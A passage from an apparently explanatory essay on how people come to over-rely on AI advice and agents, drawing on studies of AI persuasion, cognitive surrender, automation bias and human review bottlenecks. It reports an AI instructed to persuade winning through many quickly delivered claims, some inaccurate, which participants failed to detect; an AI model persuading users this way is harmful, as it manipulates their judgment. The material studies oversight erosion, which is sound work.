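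The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the proposals themselves, and the best persuaders could win up to £1,000. Even so, none of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to the various human groups.

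Forty-three of the debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could talk to it, read its instructions, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written in their place at any point in an old transcript. Afterwards, their messages were 19 percent longer and they made 54 percent more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which was not statistically significant. The AI's lead over debaters fell from 6.0 points to 4.1.

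Slowing the AI down and shortening its messages worked much better. Debaters had averaged 54 words per message and taken about 95 seconds to write each one, while the AI had written 294 words in under a second. Hackenburg and colleagues had the AI write messages of about 55 words, each delayed by about 92 seconds. Its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared (a difference of 0.0 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6). The conversations had about as many turns as before, so the AI hadn't been winning by keeping people talking longer.

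The restriction reduced the number of checkable claims the AI made in a conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims closely predicted the average shift (*R*² = 0.89, where 1 is a perfect fit). The number of *accurate* claims predicted it less well (*R*² = 0.75). Participants were also poor at recognising false claims. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no relation to whether participants thought their partner had made things up, and inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with feeling that they had learned a lot.

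The experiments don't show that the AI won by quantity alone, because shortening its messages also lowered people's ratings of how strong its arguments were, how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation. More claims might persuade because each adds something, because a longer list is more likely to contain an argument that suits the reader, or because people take a long list as a sign of a strong case. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations. In all three, though, the advantage comes from delivering a lot of material quickly, which an AI system can do without having better judgment than a person. If Ruth asks whether to pursue an eviction and gets nine considerations in two seconds, she compares them with the two or three she has thought of so far.

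*Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026) gives some idea of what happens in such a comparison. Participants answered questions, read an AI's analysis, answered again and wrote down their reasons. Some said they had deferred because they regarded the analysis as a reliable or expert source. Others had fixed on a detail the AI emphasised, or had come to worry more about a bad outcome it made vivid. These questions had correct answers, and accuracy rose from 45.7 to 57.5 percent, so on balance people benefited from being swayed. Where there is no correct answer, emphasis can change a decision in the same way without making it better. One accurate analysis could focus on a family losing its home and another on a landlord's unpaid mortgage, and Ruth could decide differently depending on which she read.

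Knowing more about an issue protected people only slightly. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among participants who knew less about the proposal and 5.4 points among those who knew more. If reliance on AI reduces what people know, as the chain implies, it should make them slightly easier to sway.

Hackenburg and colleagues' results don't transfer directly to advice. The researchers instructed the AI to persuade, but an ordinary assistant doesn't have to, and the participants were paid online survey takers talking to strangers. A trusted doctor or friend might do better against the AI than a stranger. The researchers also doubt that anyone could easily hold people's attention for 14 minutes outside a paid study. That is less of an obstacle for an assistant than for a political campaign, because a person who asks for advice has already decided to read the answer.

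### Acting on personal advice

People can change a rating without giving anything up, so it matters whether they also act differently. The fourth experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues tested this with a small amount of real money. Participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, while the AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

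In another UK AI Security Institute study, *People readily follow personal advice from AI…* (2025), Lennart Luettgau and colleagues had about 2,300 people in Britain talk with a chatbot, most of them about a personal matter such as their health, career or relationships. Two to three weeks later, about three quarters of those who had received advice said they had followed it. Their well-being was no better than that of a comparison group who had talked to the chatbot about their hobbies.

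These are people's own reports of what they did, and general well-being is a crude measure. Someone who follows sensible advice on wording an email to her manager may be glad of it without being any happier three weeks later. Still, the result is relevant to the third step of the chain, in which people check less because the advice has mostly worked out. For personal decisions, it may be hard for them to tell whether it has. A woman who takes a chatbot's advice to stay in her job never learns how the year would have gone in another one, so she can follow such advice for a long time without finding out that it makes no difference.

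### How repeated shifts add up

Most of these experiments measured the effect of a single session, whereas Ruth consults her assistant every day. Small shifts could add up, depending on how much of each remains when the next occurs.

Suppose that each conversation moves her view by *s* points on a 100-point scale, and that a fraction *r* of the total shift so far survives until the next conversation. After the first conversation her view has moved by *s*, after the second by *s* + *rs*, and after the third by *s* + *rs* + *r*²*s*. The total approaches a limit:

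maximum shift = *s* / (1 − *r*)

With *s* = 2, the shift immediately after each conversation is:

| Number of conversations | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 3.9 | 8.2 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 13.0 |
| 20 | 4.0 | 17.6 |
| Limit | 4.0 | 20.0 |

If half of the shift fades between conversations, the limit is only twice the effect of a single conversation, and Ruth almost reaches it within a week. If a tenth fades, the limit is ten times that effect. Persistence can therefore matter more than persuasiveness. Doubling *s* doubles the limit, but raising *r* from 0.5 to 0.9 multiplies it by five. An assistant that has little influence in any one conversation could still have a large effect over a year if most of each shift persists.

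The formula assumes that every conversation shifts Ruth's judgment in the same direction. If the assistant sometimes favours leniency and sometimes firmness, depending on how she words the question, the shifts largely cancel out. The formula also assumes that nothing shifts her judgment back between conversations. A colleague who moved her one point the other way each time would halve the limit at *r* = 0.9, from 20 points to 10.

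The shift from each conversation probably shrinks as a person comes to agree with the assistant, because there is less room to move them. Suppose the assistant's position starts 50 points from Ruth's and each conversation closes 4 percent of the remaining distance. The first conversation still moves her by 2 points, but the limit at *r* = 0.9 is about 15 points rather than 20. At *r* = 0.5 the limit hardly changes.

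The best evidence on whether these effects last comes from a follow-up survey by Hackenburg and colleagues in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. Among people who answered again, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 15 percent of its original size. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Neither effect was detectable in a new decision about donating. The follow-up was not preregistered.

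Repeating such a conversation every ten months would add little to the effect of the first. With *s* = 12.9 and *r* = 0.15, the limit is about 15 points. The figure for daily or weekly use depends on how the shift faded between measurements, which can't be determined from one follow-up per person. If it faded at a steady rate over ten months, about 83 percent would remain from one month to the next, and monthly shifts of 2 points would level off at nearly 12. If most of it vanished within days, much less would carry over each month. But the last 15 percent might then be unusually durable, in which case the formula would no longer apply. If that part never faded, each 2-point conversation would leave a permanent shift of 0.3 points. Fifty conversations would leave 15 points, and the total would keep growing with each one after that.

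To decide between these possibilities, researchers would need an experiment in which the same people discuss the same issue with an AI many times. Participants in the first three experiments could return for several sessions, but each session within an experiment was about a different issue. Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations as a question for future research.

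## How people stop checking advice

By winter, Ruth reads only the first few lines of a reply before she sends the letter. This could be laziness or a sensible response to an assistant that has almost always been right.

### What it costs to find an error

Suppose the assistant gets one answer in 200 wrong, and Ruth needs two minutes to check an answer against the tenant's file. On average she has to check 200 answers to find one error, so each error she finds costs her 400 minutes. If an uncaught error would cost 600 minutes to put right, because the tenant appeals, say, she should check every answer. If it would cost 60 minutes, she does better to let the errors through and deal with them afterwards. Checking pays when

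error rate × cost of an uncaught error > cost of a check

The time she spends per error found is the cost of a check divided by the error rate, so it rises as the assistant improves:

| Error rate | Minutes of checking per error found |
|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 40 |
| 1 in 200 | 400 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 4,000 |

A better assistant can therefore lead to more uncaught errors. Suppose each uncaught error takes up 300 minutes of Ruth's time, while a check takes two minutes and catches every error. When the assistant is wrong once in 20 answers, Ruth should check everything. Over 1,000 answers, she spends 2,000 minutes checking and catches all 50 errors. Once the assistant is wrong only once in 200 answers, she should stop checking. Five errors then get through and take up 1,500 minutes. She saves 500 minutes, but five tenants now receive a wrong letter, up from none.

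Whether Ruth checks also depends on who loses time when a letter is wrong. If a wrong letter takes 60 minutes of her time and 540 of the tenant's, checking is worth it for the two of them together but not for her alone. This calculation also leaves out the practice she gets from checking.

The rule works only if Ruth knows the error rate, and once she stops checking she can't update her estimate. Suppose a benefit rule changes in April and the assistant keeps applying the old one, so that it is now wrong once in 20. Finding an error would take only 40 minutes of checking, so checking would save time even for errors that lose her 60 minutes. But Ruth stopped checking in winter, when errors were rare, and she would have to check some answers to discover that errors have become more common.

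Spot checks would help. If she spent 40 minutes a month checking 20 random answers, she would have about a 26 percent chance of seeing at least one error in three months at the old rate, and about a 95 percent chance at the new one. At the old rate, though, a month of spot checks prevents a tenth of an error on average, which saves her six minutes if each error would waste 60. The checks are useful almost entirely for learning about the assistant, so they are as easy to skip as making her own predictions first.

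### Complacency and trust in older machines

Researchers raised this problem in studies of aircraft, ships and factories long before chatbots. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed studies of two tendencies that researchers had usually considered separately. *Automation complacency* is a failure to monitor a machine closely enough. It occurs when people do several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the machine for their attention. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence, or to miss what the machine fails to report.

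Researchers distinguish complacency from automation bias in different ways. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues studied the first failure after a run of correct performance. They associate incorrect advice with automation bias and missing advice with complacency. If Ruth's assistant gives the wrong repayment figure, she can check it against the file, but if it fails to mention a hardship fund, she will notice only if she already knows about the fund.

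*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes cases where people relied on automation too much or too little. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Some operators in paper mills, however, rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour. Someone may trust a machine and still not use it because setting it up takes too much effort.

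Trust is *calibrated* when it matches what the machine can do. Overtrust leads people to rely on a machine where they shouldn't, and distrust leads them to reject it where it would help. When trust has high *functional specificity*, a person trusts some of a machine's functions more than others. When it has high *temporal specificity*, their trust changes with the machine's performance from moment to moment. Ruth's trust in her assistant was well calibrated in winter. It became overtrust in April because the assistant got worse and she had stopped checking its advice.

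A trusting disposition may not be what stops people from checking advice. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4 percent of its failures, against 18.7 percent for low scorers, when the machine's reliability was constant. They suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the machine, but say this needs more research.

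### Following an assistant that is wrong half the time

Unlike an autopilot, a chatbot gives reasons, which a person can read and test. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) used three preregistered experiments with 1,372 participants to study whether people do so. Participants answered seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which uses puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Checking such an answer takes a few seconds of arithmetic.

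In the first experiment, held in a university laboratory, 238 participants could consult a chatbot, GPT-4o, and another 121 worked alone. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some randomly chosen questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation. Those with the chatbot opened it for slightly more than half of the questions. When they did, they followed 92.7 percent of its correct answers and 79.8 percent of its wrong ones.

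The second figure overstates how often the chatbot misled people, because its wrong answers were ones people tend to think of on their own. People without the chatbot got 45.8 percent of the questions right. Those with access got 71.0 percent right where it was correct and 31.5 percent where it was wrong. These scores include questions on which they never opened it. If the people who opened it would otherwise have done as well as the group working alone, then in about 27 percent of cases its wrong advice led them to miss a question they would have got right. In most of the other cases, they would have been wrong without it.

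Participants would probably have been less confident without the chatbot. Average confidence was 77 percent with it and 65 percent without it, even though about half its answers were wrong. Those who happened to receive more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

Shaw and Nave call this pattern *cognitive surrender*: adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny, so that it overrides one's own intuition and deliberation. They distinguish it from *cognitive offloading*, in which a person hands part of a task to a tool, such as a calculator, but keeps reasoning. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI systems as human, makes the same distinction and describes surrender as the case in which the AI's output "supersedes rather than supports the user's judgment".

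The experiments could not show directly whether people checked the chatbot's answers. When people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, Shaw and Nave counted accepting the answer as surrender and correcting it as offloading. Across all three experiments, 73.2 percent of these cases were surrender and 19.7 percent were offloading. In the rest, people rejected the chatbot's answer but gave another wrong one. This measure would count people as surrendering even if they had already made the same mistake themselves, or had read the chatbot's explanation carefully and found it convincing. Shaw and Nave also say that surrender isn't always irrational.

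The effort of checking can explain some of this behaviour. Nobody in the first experiment earned anything for a right answer, so even a few seconds of arithmetic may not have seemed worthwhile. In the third experiment, run online with 450 people, about half received 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each question whether they had been right. Each participant also answered one question without the chatbot, to measure what people could do unaided.

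| Percent of questions | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Followed correct advice, if consulted | 87.6 | 92.2 |
| Followed wrong advice, if consulted | 80.0 | 57.7 |
| Right without the chatbot | 42.4 | 64.2 |
| Right when the chatbot was correct | 68.5 | 81.0 |
| Right when the chatbot was wrong | 30.7 | 45.5 |

Payment and feedback more than doubled the rate at which people rejected wrong advice, without making them reject more of the correct advice. But they improved people's unaided answers even more, so wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 19 points with payment and feedback, compared with about 12 points without them. That increase may be due to chance, because each person answered only one question unaided, but there is no sign that the harm from wrong advice shrank.

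The remaining 57.7 percent is harder to attribute to the effort of checking. With a chatbot that is wrong half the time, it takes two checks on average to find an error rather than 200, and the feedback gave people a chance to notice how often it was wrong. Perhaps they trusted it because they had spent months using better chatbots, or perhaps the explanations convinced them. Because payment and feedback always came together, the experiment can't show which of them helped. This matters for Ruth, who has a salary and a reputation to protect but seldom finds out whether a letter was right.

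In Shaw and Nave's puzzles, people who said they trusted AI more were also more likely to follow its wrong answers, which seems to conflict with the 1993 result. But the trusting participants in the 1993 experiment could see the machine fail, while Shaw and Nave's had to work out for themselves that the AI was wrong.

### The disappearance of "I don't know"

A person with no reliable answer can also decline to give one. Shaw and Nave did not measure this, but *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) did, in five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always say they didn't know. Some could also get an AI's answer.

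The researchers chose these questions because the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, got them wrong almost every time. Online text rarely mentions such details. GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash often answered the same questions correctly, although all three failed on the hardest one. The experiments therefore measure what people do with wrong advice, not how often AI advice is wrong.

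In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36 percent of the questions, while those who could consult it declined 6 percent. In a repeat with pre-recorded AI answers, the figures were 44 and 3 percent. The remaining experiments paid some participants 10 cents for each correct answer, deducted 10 cents for each wrong one and paid nothing for "I don't know". In the fourth, these participants saw a reminder of the payment rules before every question. In the fifth, the AI's answer appeared automatically, the opposite of prompting people to think first.

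| Experiment | Payment | "I don't know", no AI (%) | "I don't know", with AI (%) | Correct, no AI (%) | Correct, with AI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third (812 people) | No | 17 | 1 | 28 | 10 |
| | Yes | 21 | 2 | 33 | 17 |
| Fourth (843 people) | No | 32 | 2 | 28 | 11 |
| | Yes | 41 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| Fifth (853 people) | No | 35 | 1 | 27 | 7 |
| | Yes | 39 | 7 | 27 | 14 |

Without payment, people with AI answered more questions than people without it but got about a third as many right (9.2 percent against 27.5 percent), so some of them must have given up correct answers they could have reached alone. Confidence, which the third experiment asked about, rose from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale. In Anthropic's trial, too, people's confidence was no guide to how well they did.

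Payment made people more careful. In the fourth experiment, paid participants with AI consulted it on 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 for unpaid participants, and declined to answer a little more often. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that having AI would weaken the effect of payment on "I don't know" answers, but they found no evidence that it did. Still, payment had a small effect compared with the AI. Based on the percentages for the fourth experiment, a paid participant could expect to lose about 3 cents over the six questions without AI and about 36 cents with it, when declining every question would have cost nothing.

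Sensible delegation could explain these results, although Marcoccia and colleagues argue that it can't because the advice was nearly always wrong. Participants did not know that the researchers had picked questions the AI would fail, and unless they already knew an answer, they had no sign that the AI had got it wrong. A person who believes, from experience, that chatbots are usually right about films has a good reason to answer instead of saying "I don't know". The experiments show that people's sense of their own ignorance offers little protection when a normally reliable adviser is wrong, but not that people were foolish to trust it. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether "I don't know" disappears to the same degree when the advice is usually correct.

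"I don't know" is often a useful answer for Ruth, because it prompts her to phone the tenant or ask a colleague. If the assistant always gives a plausible answer, she may stop noticing which files need those checks.

### When people reject good advice

Much evidence also shows that people take too little advice. Marcoccia and colleagues cite a 2006 review by Bonaccio and Dalal, which found that people typically move only about a third of the way towards an adviser's view when averaging the two views would be more accurate. In 2015 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named a similar tendency with machines *algorithm aversion*. As Shaw and Nave summarise it, people often use an algorithm less after seeing it make a mistake. The doctors in the trial by Goh and colleagues also did not use good advice.

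In Shaw and Nave's own experiments, people often made too little use of the chatbot. In the second, which gave some people only 30 seconds per question, 170 of the 485 participants used the chatbot once or never. In the first, people got 71 percent of the questions right when the chatbot was correct, though copying its answers would have given them a perfect score on those questions. People in the first experiment also followed bad advice, and an average over the good and bad advice would hide both problems.

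Which tendency prevails seems to depend partly on whether people see the AI's mistakes. Algorithm aversion begins after people see an algorithm make an error. People in the film experiments got no feedback and followed the AI most of the time. Shaw and Nave's participants became more selective when they learned after each question whether they had been right.

PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, an article for healthcare professionals, also reports that people who are confident in their own decisions are less prone to automation bias. People answering the film questions without AI rated their confidence at only 30 out of 100, so they had little reason to trust their own answer over a fluent reply. A doctor who already has a diagnosis in mind may have much more reason to do so. The article also cites a 2007 finding that people question a system less once they think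 it is reliable at least 70 percent of the time.

The kind of task also matters. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people often prefer an algorithm's judgment to a human's in structured tasks. Familiarity seems to increase reliance too. Lee and See describe a study in which pilots, who were used to automation, relied on it more than students did.

If these patterns apply to Ruth, algorithm aversion would protect her mainly at the start. In spring and summer she trusts her own judgment and still opens the files, so she catches the assistant's mistakes and trusts it less. By winter she is less sure of herself and sees fewer of its mistakes, which both make her more likely to follow its advice. The experiments don't test this, because none followed the same people for months.

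If Ruth discovered a serious error, she would probably start checking again, at least for a while. If the assistant tells a tenant that he owes twice what he does, he will call the same day. But if it leads her to refuse a repayment plan to a tenant who would have kept to it, he may just move out, and she will never learn that it was a mistake.

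## How faster decisions leave people out

Ruth's checks take up her time and keep other people waiting. When delays cause serious problems, an assistant can gain influence over decisions even if its judgment is no better than hers.

Suppose she has to choose a tenant for an empty flat that loses £30 in rent a day, and a bad choice costs her employer £1,500. The assistant recommends an applicant at once. Ruth has other files to finish and can't decide for three days, which costs £90. Waiting for her pays when

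gain in accuracy × cost of a wrong decision > cost of waiting

Her accuracy would therefore have to be more than 6 percentage points higher than the assistant's (90 / 1,500). If it were only 5 points higher, her employer would still save money by taking the assistant's less accurate advice. The thinking may take her ten minutes, but nearly all of the delay comes from her other files, so the cost of waiting depends mostly on how busy she is.

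### The first proposal

A fast answer usually arrives before the person has formed their own. It can act as a *default*, which takes effect unless somebody objects, or as an *anchor*, which later estimates stay close to. In a demonstration of anchoring published in 1974, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a rigged wheel of fortune and asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median guess was 25 when the wheel stopped at 10, and 45 when it stopped at 65. An assistant's proposal, unlike the wheel's number, is at least about the question, so staying close to it makes more sense.

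Suppose Ruth would have asked a tenant to repay £80 a month, but the assistant suggests £120 before she has thought about it. She finds that too high, but lowers it only halfway, to £100. If she had settled on £80 first and then moved a third of the way towards the assistant's figure, as people typically do with advice, she would have asked for about £93.

The evidence is mixed on whether it matters that the AI goes first. In the film experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, unpaid participants got fewer questions right when the AI's answer appeared automatically than when they had to ask for it, though the two setups were tested in separate experiments. The clinicians in *From Tool to Teammate* scored slightly higher when the AI gave its opinion first, and staying close to a first proposal can help if the proposal is good.

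An assistant can also propose the options a user chooses from. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) classified the reasons Claude Code stops work on its own. The most common, at 35 percent, was to offer the user a choice between approaches it had come up with. The user still decides, but starts from options the assistant proposed.

### More proposals than anyone can consider

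Suppose Ruth can properly consider 40 proposals in an eight-hour day, at 12 minutes each.

| Proposals a day | Share she can consider | Left over each day |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100% | 0 |
| 50 | 80% | 10 |
| 200 | 20% | 160 |

If she reads 40 proposals a day and lets the rest wait, then with 50 arriving each day she is five days behind after 20 working days. With 200 arriving each day, she is 80 days behind. If she reads a random 40 of the 200 and approves the others unread, she finds about two of the day's ten errors, assuming one proposal in 20 contains an error. If she divides her time equally among all 200, each gets 2.4 minutes, which might be enough to check a figure but hardly enough to consider whether the tenant should have a plan at all.

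When Ruth approves 160 proposals unread, she relies on the assistant for at least 80 percent of her decisions, though she may trust it no more than before and still thinks carefully about 40 cases a day. Unlike the loss of vigilance described in the previous section, this reliance would occur even if she were perfectly diligent.

She may not have lost anything, though. If nobody would have dealt with the other 160 cases without the assistant, she makes as many decisions as before, and some tenants get an answer they would not otherwise have had. But she is responsible for all 200 decisions and knows the reasons for only 40 of them.

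Programming offers some evidence of what happens to the surplus. A *pull request* is a proposed change to a program that somebody else has to review. Tech Trenches' *If AI Writes It and Nobody Reads It, What's Your Job?* reports an analysis of 8.1 million pull requests by LinearB, which sells software for tracking engineers' work. A quarter of the requests written by agents waited more than 17.6 hours for a reviewer, while a quarter of those written without AI waited more than 3.4 hours. Within 30 days, reviewers had accepted 32.7 percent of the AI requests and 84.4 percent of the manual ones. Much of the surplus apparently waits or is never accepted, which is better for human control than reviewers approving it unread.

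But people do approve things without reading them. Danjou, in *the human is the new bottleneck*, describes approving an agent's output without checking it because nine others are waiting. In a survey of 6,000 workers by Glean, another software vendor, 41 percent said they sometimes deliver AI-generated work they couldn't explain if asked. Tech Trenches found no measurement of how much AI output goes unread.

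As AI tools have improved, software developers' output of code has risen more than their output of finished software. Diario TI, a technology news site, summarises a working paper by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang on more than 500,000 developers. Successive generations of AI tools were associated with a 240 percent rise in commits (saved changes to code), an 80 percent rise in projects and a 30 percent rise in published releases. Slow human review could explain this pattern, but so could a lack of demand for more software.

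### Agents and people at Anthropic

The most detailed figures on this imbalance come from Anthropic, which makes AI agents. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) studied the company's workforce using internal records, surveys and 17 interviews. They estimate that agents' working hours passed employees' in March 2026. By August, the agents that employees directed themselves were working six hours for every human hour, and 19 in research departments.

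These ratios are a poor measure of how much of the work people and agents each do. According to Diario TI, the researchers assumed a 40-hour week for each person, but for agents they added up the running time of every agent and subagent, leaving out waits of more than 30 minutes. Five agents running at the same time for an hour therefore count as five hours, whether or not they produce anything useful.

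In interactive sessions, agents spent about 80 percent of the time waiting for people. Suppose an agent works for 12 minutes of an hour-long session and waits for the other 48. Making the agent twice as fast would shorten the session to 54 minutes. If the person responded twice as fast, it would take 36 minutes, and without the person it would take 12. So when agents are already this fast, an employer in a hurry gains far more by cutting the human part than by buying a faster agent. This doesn't show that the employer should be in a hurry, and Hochstein (2026) points out in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that the researchers never discuss whether idle agents matter to the business.

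Wilmers and colleagues also estimated how long employees would need to read everything their agents write in a week. According to Hochstein, the estimate assumes a reading speed of 250 words a minute and 0.75 words per token (the unit in which language models produce text). *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*, in Financial Express, is the source of the figure for sales.

| Department | Hours to read one week's output |
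|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 |
| Sales | 35 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 |
| Engineering and research | 424 |

An engineer who spent 40 hours a week doing nothing but reading would get through about 9 percent of the output. For non-technical staff, Infobae gives the figure as more than half a working day per week, but Wilmers and colleagues themselves give half the work week.

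People don't need to read everything their agents send them, but they do need to read the important parts, and agents seem to be poor at pointing those out. One engineer complained that agents request help with trivia as urgently as with emergencies. Employees have responded by building systems to manage their agents, and the share of interactive sessions spent on this work rose from 10 to 22 percent between autumn 2025 and spring 2026. Some use an agent to sort other agents' requests, or have one agent review another's output. This saves attention, but it also means that software selects what people get to consider.

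The speed has not visibly lowered code quality. According to Financial Express, the researchers found that people later deleted or reversed AI-written code about as often as human-written code, with no significant difference. They caution that more code is not necessarily better code, and these measures would miss many kinds of flaws.

Anthropic is also far from typical, because it builds the models and has arranged its work around them. Two of the four researchers are economists there. The researchers compared 192 engineers who took up coding agents with 74 who didn't during the same period, and output rose sharply in the first group. But the company didn't assign agents at random, and engineers with bigger projects had more reason to take them up, so the comparison can't show how much of the rise the agents caused.

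### How approval changes with experience

Claude Code by default asks users to approve each action, such as editing a file, but they can turn this off. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20 percent of sessions, and that the share rose to more than 40 percent by 750 sessions. People evidently override defaults they find inconvenient. But they have less reason to resist accepting an assistant's proposals by default, because that saves them effort, whereas approving each action interrupts them repeatedly.

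Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent). Anthropic interprets this as people moving from approving each step beforehand to watching and intervening when something goes wrong. If Ruth worked this way, she would let the letters go out without approving each one and stop any that looked odd.

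That may be a sensible way to use limited time. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. But a count of interruptions leaves out errors that users never noticed. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been more willing to delegate from the start, in which case experience explains less of the change. And the data don't show whether people who approve each action by hand read it first.

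People supervise agents less closely on complex work. Among customers who build their own software on Anthropic's models, a person was involved in some way in 87 percent of the actions on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on the most complex. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, which is Ruth's problem with 200 proposals. The data for all these figures end in early 2026, and agents have improved a good deal since.

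### Deciding against the clock

A shortage of time could also make people rely more on AI within a single decision. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, a 30-second limit per question lowered people's scores when they worked alone. Correct advice from the chatbot recovered part of the loss, while wrong advice lowered accuracy with or without the limit. But time pressure gives people a reason to use an AI only when asking it is quicker than working out the answer themselves, and the limit may have discouraged people from using the chatbot because opening it and typing a question takes time.

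Emely Rosbach and colleagues (2024) had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, with and without AI advice. Wrong advice led the experts to abandon a correct first estimate 7 percent of the time. Time pressure did not make this happen more often, but it appeared to make the experts rely more heavily on the wrong advice when it did. With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect on frequency. On this evidence, a deadline on each decision increases reliance less than a queue so long that people have no time for most decisions.

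### Competitors who deliberate less

An employer can give people more time to deliberate only if it can afford to be slower than its rivals. Suppose two firms compete for 100 customers, who take the first offer they get. A firm that deliberates earns an average of £800 per customer, while one that decides at once makes more mistakes and earns £600. If both firms deliberate, they split the customers and earn £40,000 each. If only one decides at once, it earns £60,000 and the other earns nothing. If both decide at once, each earns £30,000.

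Each firm does better by deciding quickly, whatever the other does, but together they end up £20,000 poorer than if both had deliberated. This can happen even if neither firm's managers think quick decisions are good.

The fast firm gains from speed only if it wins more than two thirds of the market. With 60 of the 100 customers, it would earn £36,000, less than the £40,000 it gets by deliberating. Competition therefore pushes people out of decisions where a slight delay means losing the customer, but the pressure is much weaker where customers care about the result and are willing to wait for it.

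There is little evidence from real firms. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, quotes an Anthropic employee on the "eternal pressure" to move as fast as possible and use Claude for everything. This remark fits the model, but on its own it can't show whether rivals cause the pressure or whether anyone reviews less because of it.

### When waiting is cheap

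In a few settings, people are too slow to respond. TinyFish, a vendor's newsletter, reports that the trading firm Knight Capital lost $460 million in 45 minutes while 97 automated alerts went unread. The firm lost about $10 million a minute on average, so even a short pause to work out what was happening would have been very expensive.

Bringing people in only after something has gone wrong can limit what they contribute. TinyFish reports that Alibaba's shopping platform Taobao let AI agents handle customer service and passed some conversations to human staff. Staff who took over late, when the customer was already unhappy, wrote fewer messages, asked fewer questions and offered fewer solutions. They were still formally in charge of the conversation but had less left to do.

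Most of Ruth's work can wait, unlike trading. A letter about three months' arrears can generally go out tomorrow, and the tenant may not notice. Delay can even save effort. Osmani, in *The Orchestration Tax is You*, advises programmers to let agents' work pile up and review it in one sitting, because returning to each piece cold takes longer. Ronacher, also a programmer, describes a project that limits incoming work by automatically closing pull requests from people who aren't already trusted.

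Waiting also keeps mistakes from piling up. Zechner (2026) argues that agents, by default, don't learn to stop repeating an error as people eventually do, so small flaws compound when no human slows the work down. However, only 0.8 percent of the actions in Anthropic's sample of customers' agents looked irreversible, so acting first and correcting later could often be reasonable, as long as somebody finds the mistake before other work depends on it.

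Faster decisions might improve human judgment if people spent the time they save on harder questions. If the assistant saves Ruth ten minutes on each of 40 files, she gains nearly seven hours, which she could spend on the two or three families who face eviction. Her employer could instead use those hours to double the number of flats she looks after.

At Anthropic, both seem to be happening. The median employee spends 20 percent more time in meetings than a year ago, and technical staff without managerial duties spend 16 percent more. Hochstein reports the researchers' hypothesis that engineers now do more strategic work, which takes more discussion among people. But Quiroz-Gutierrez attributes part of the overall rise to company growth and hiring for non-technical roles. She adds that employees take on harder problems as soon as a new model is available. The meeting figures come from calendars,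 so they don't measure how carefully people considered anything.

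## What happens to skill, confidence and persistence

The assistant saves Ruth hours that she used to spend working through ordinary files. According to the chain, losing this practice should make her worse at judging and acting alone. That could happen in three ways, which are easy to confuse because in each case the tenant at the desk on the afternoon of the outage gets no help.

Ruth may have forgotten how to draw up a repayment plan. This is *deskilling*, and detecting it requires comparing what she can do now with what she could do before. Her colleague Sam, who joined in winter, never learned to draw up a plan without the assistant. Some writers on medical training call this "never-skilling", and it would show up only in a comparison with someone who learned the job without AI. Alternatively, Ruth may still know how to draw up a plan but give up after two minutes because working it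 out now feels like too much trouble.

These problems need different responses. Practice might bring back a skill that Ruth has forgotten, but Sam would need teaching he never had. If Ruth has merely stopped trying, she might need only a good enough reason to keep going.

### Taking the AI away without warning

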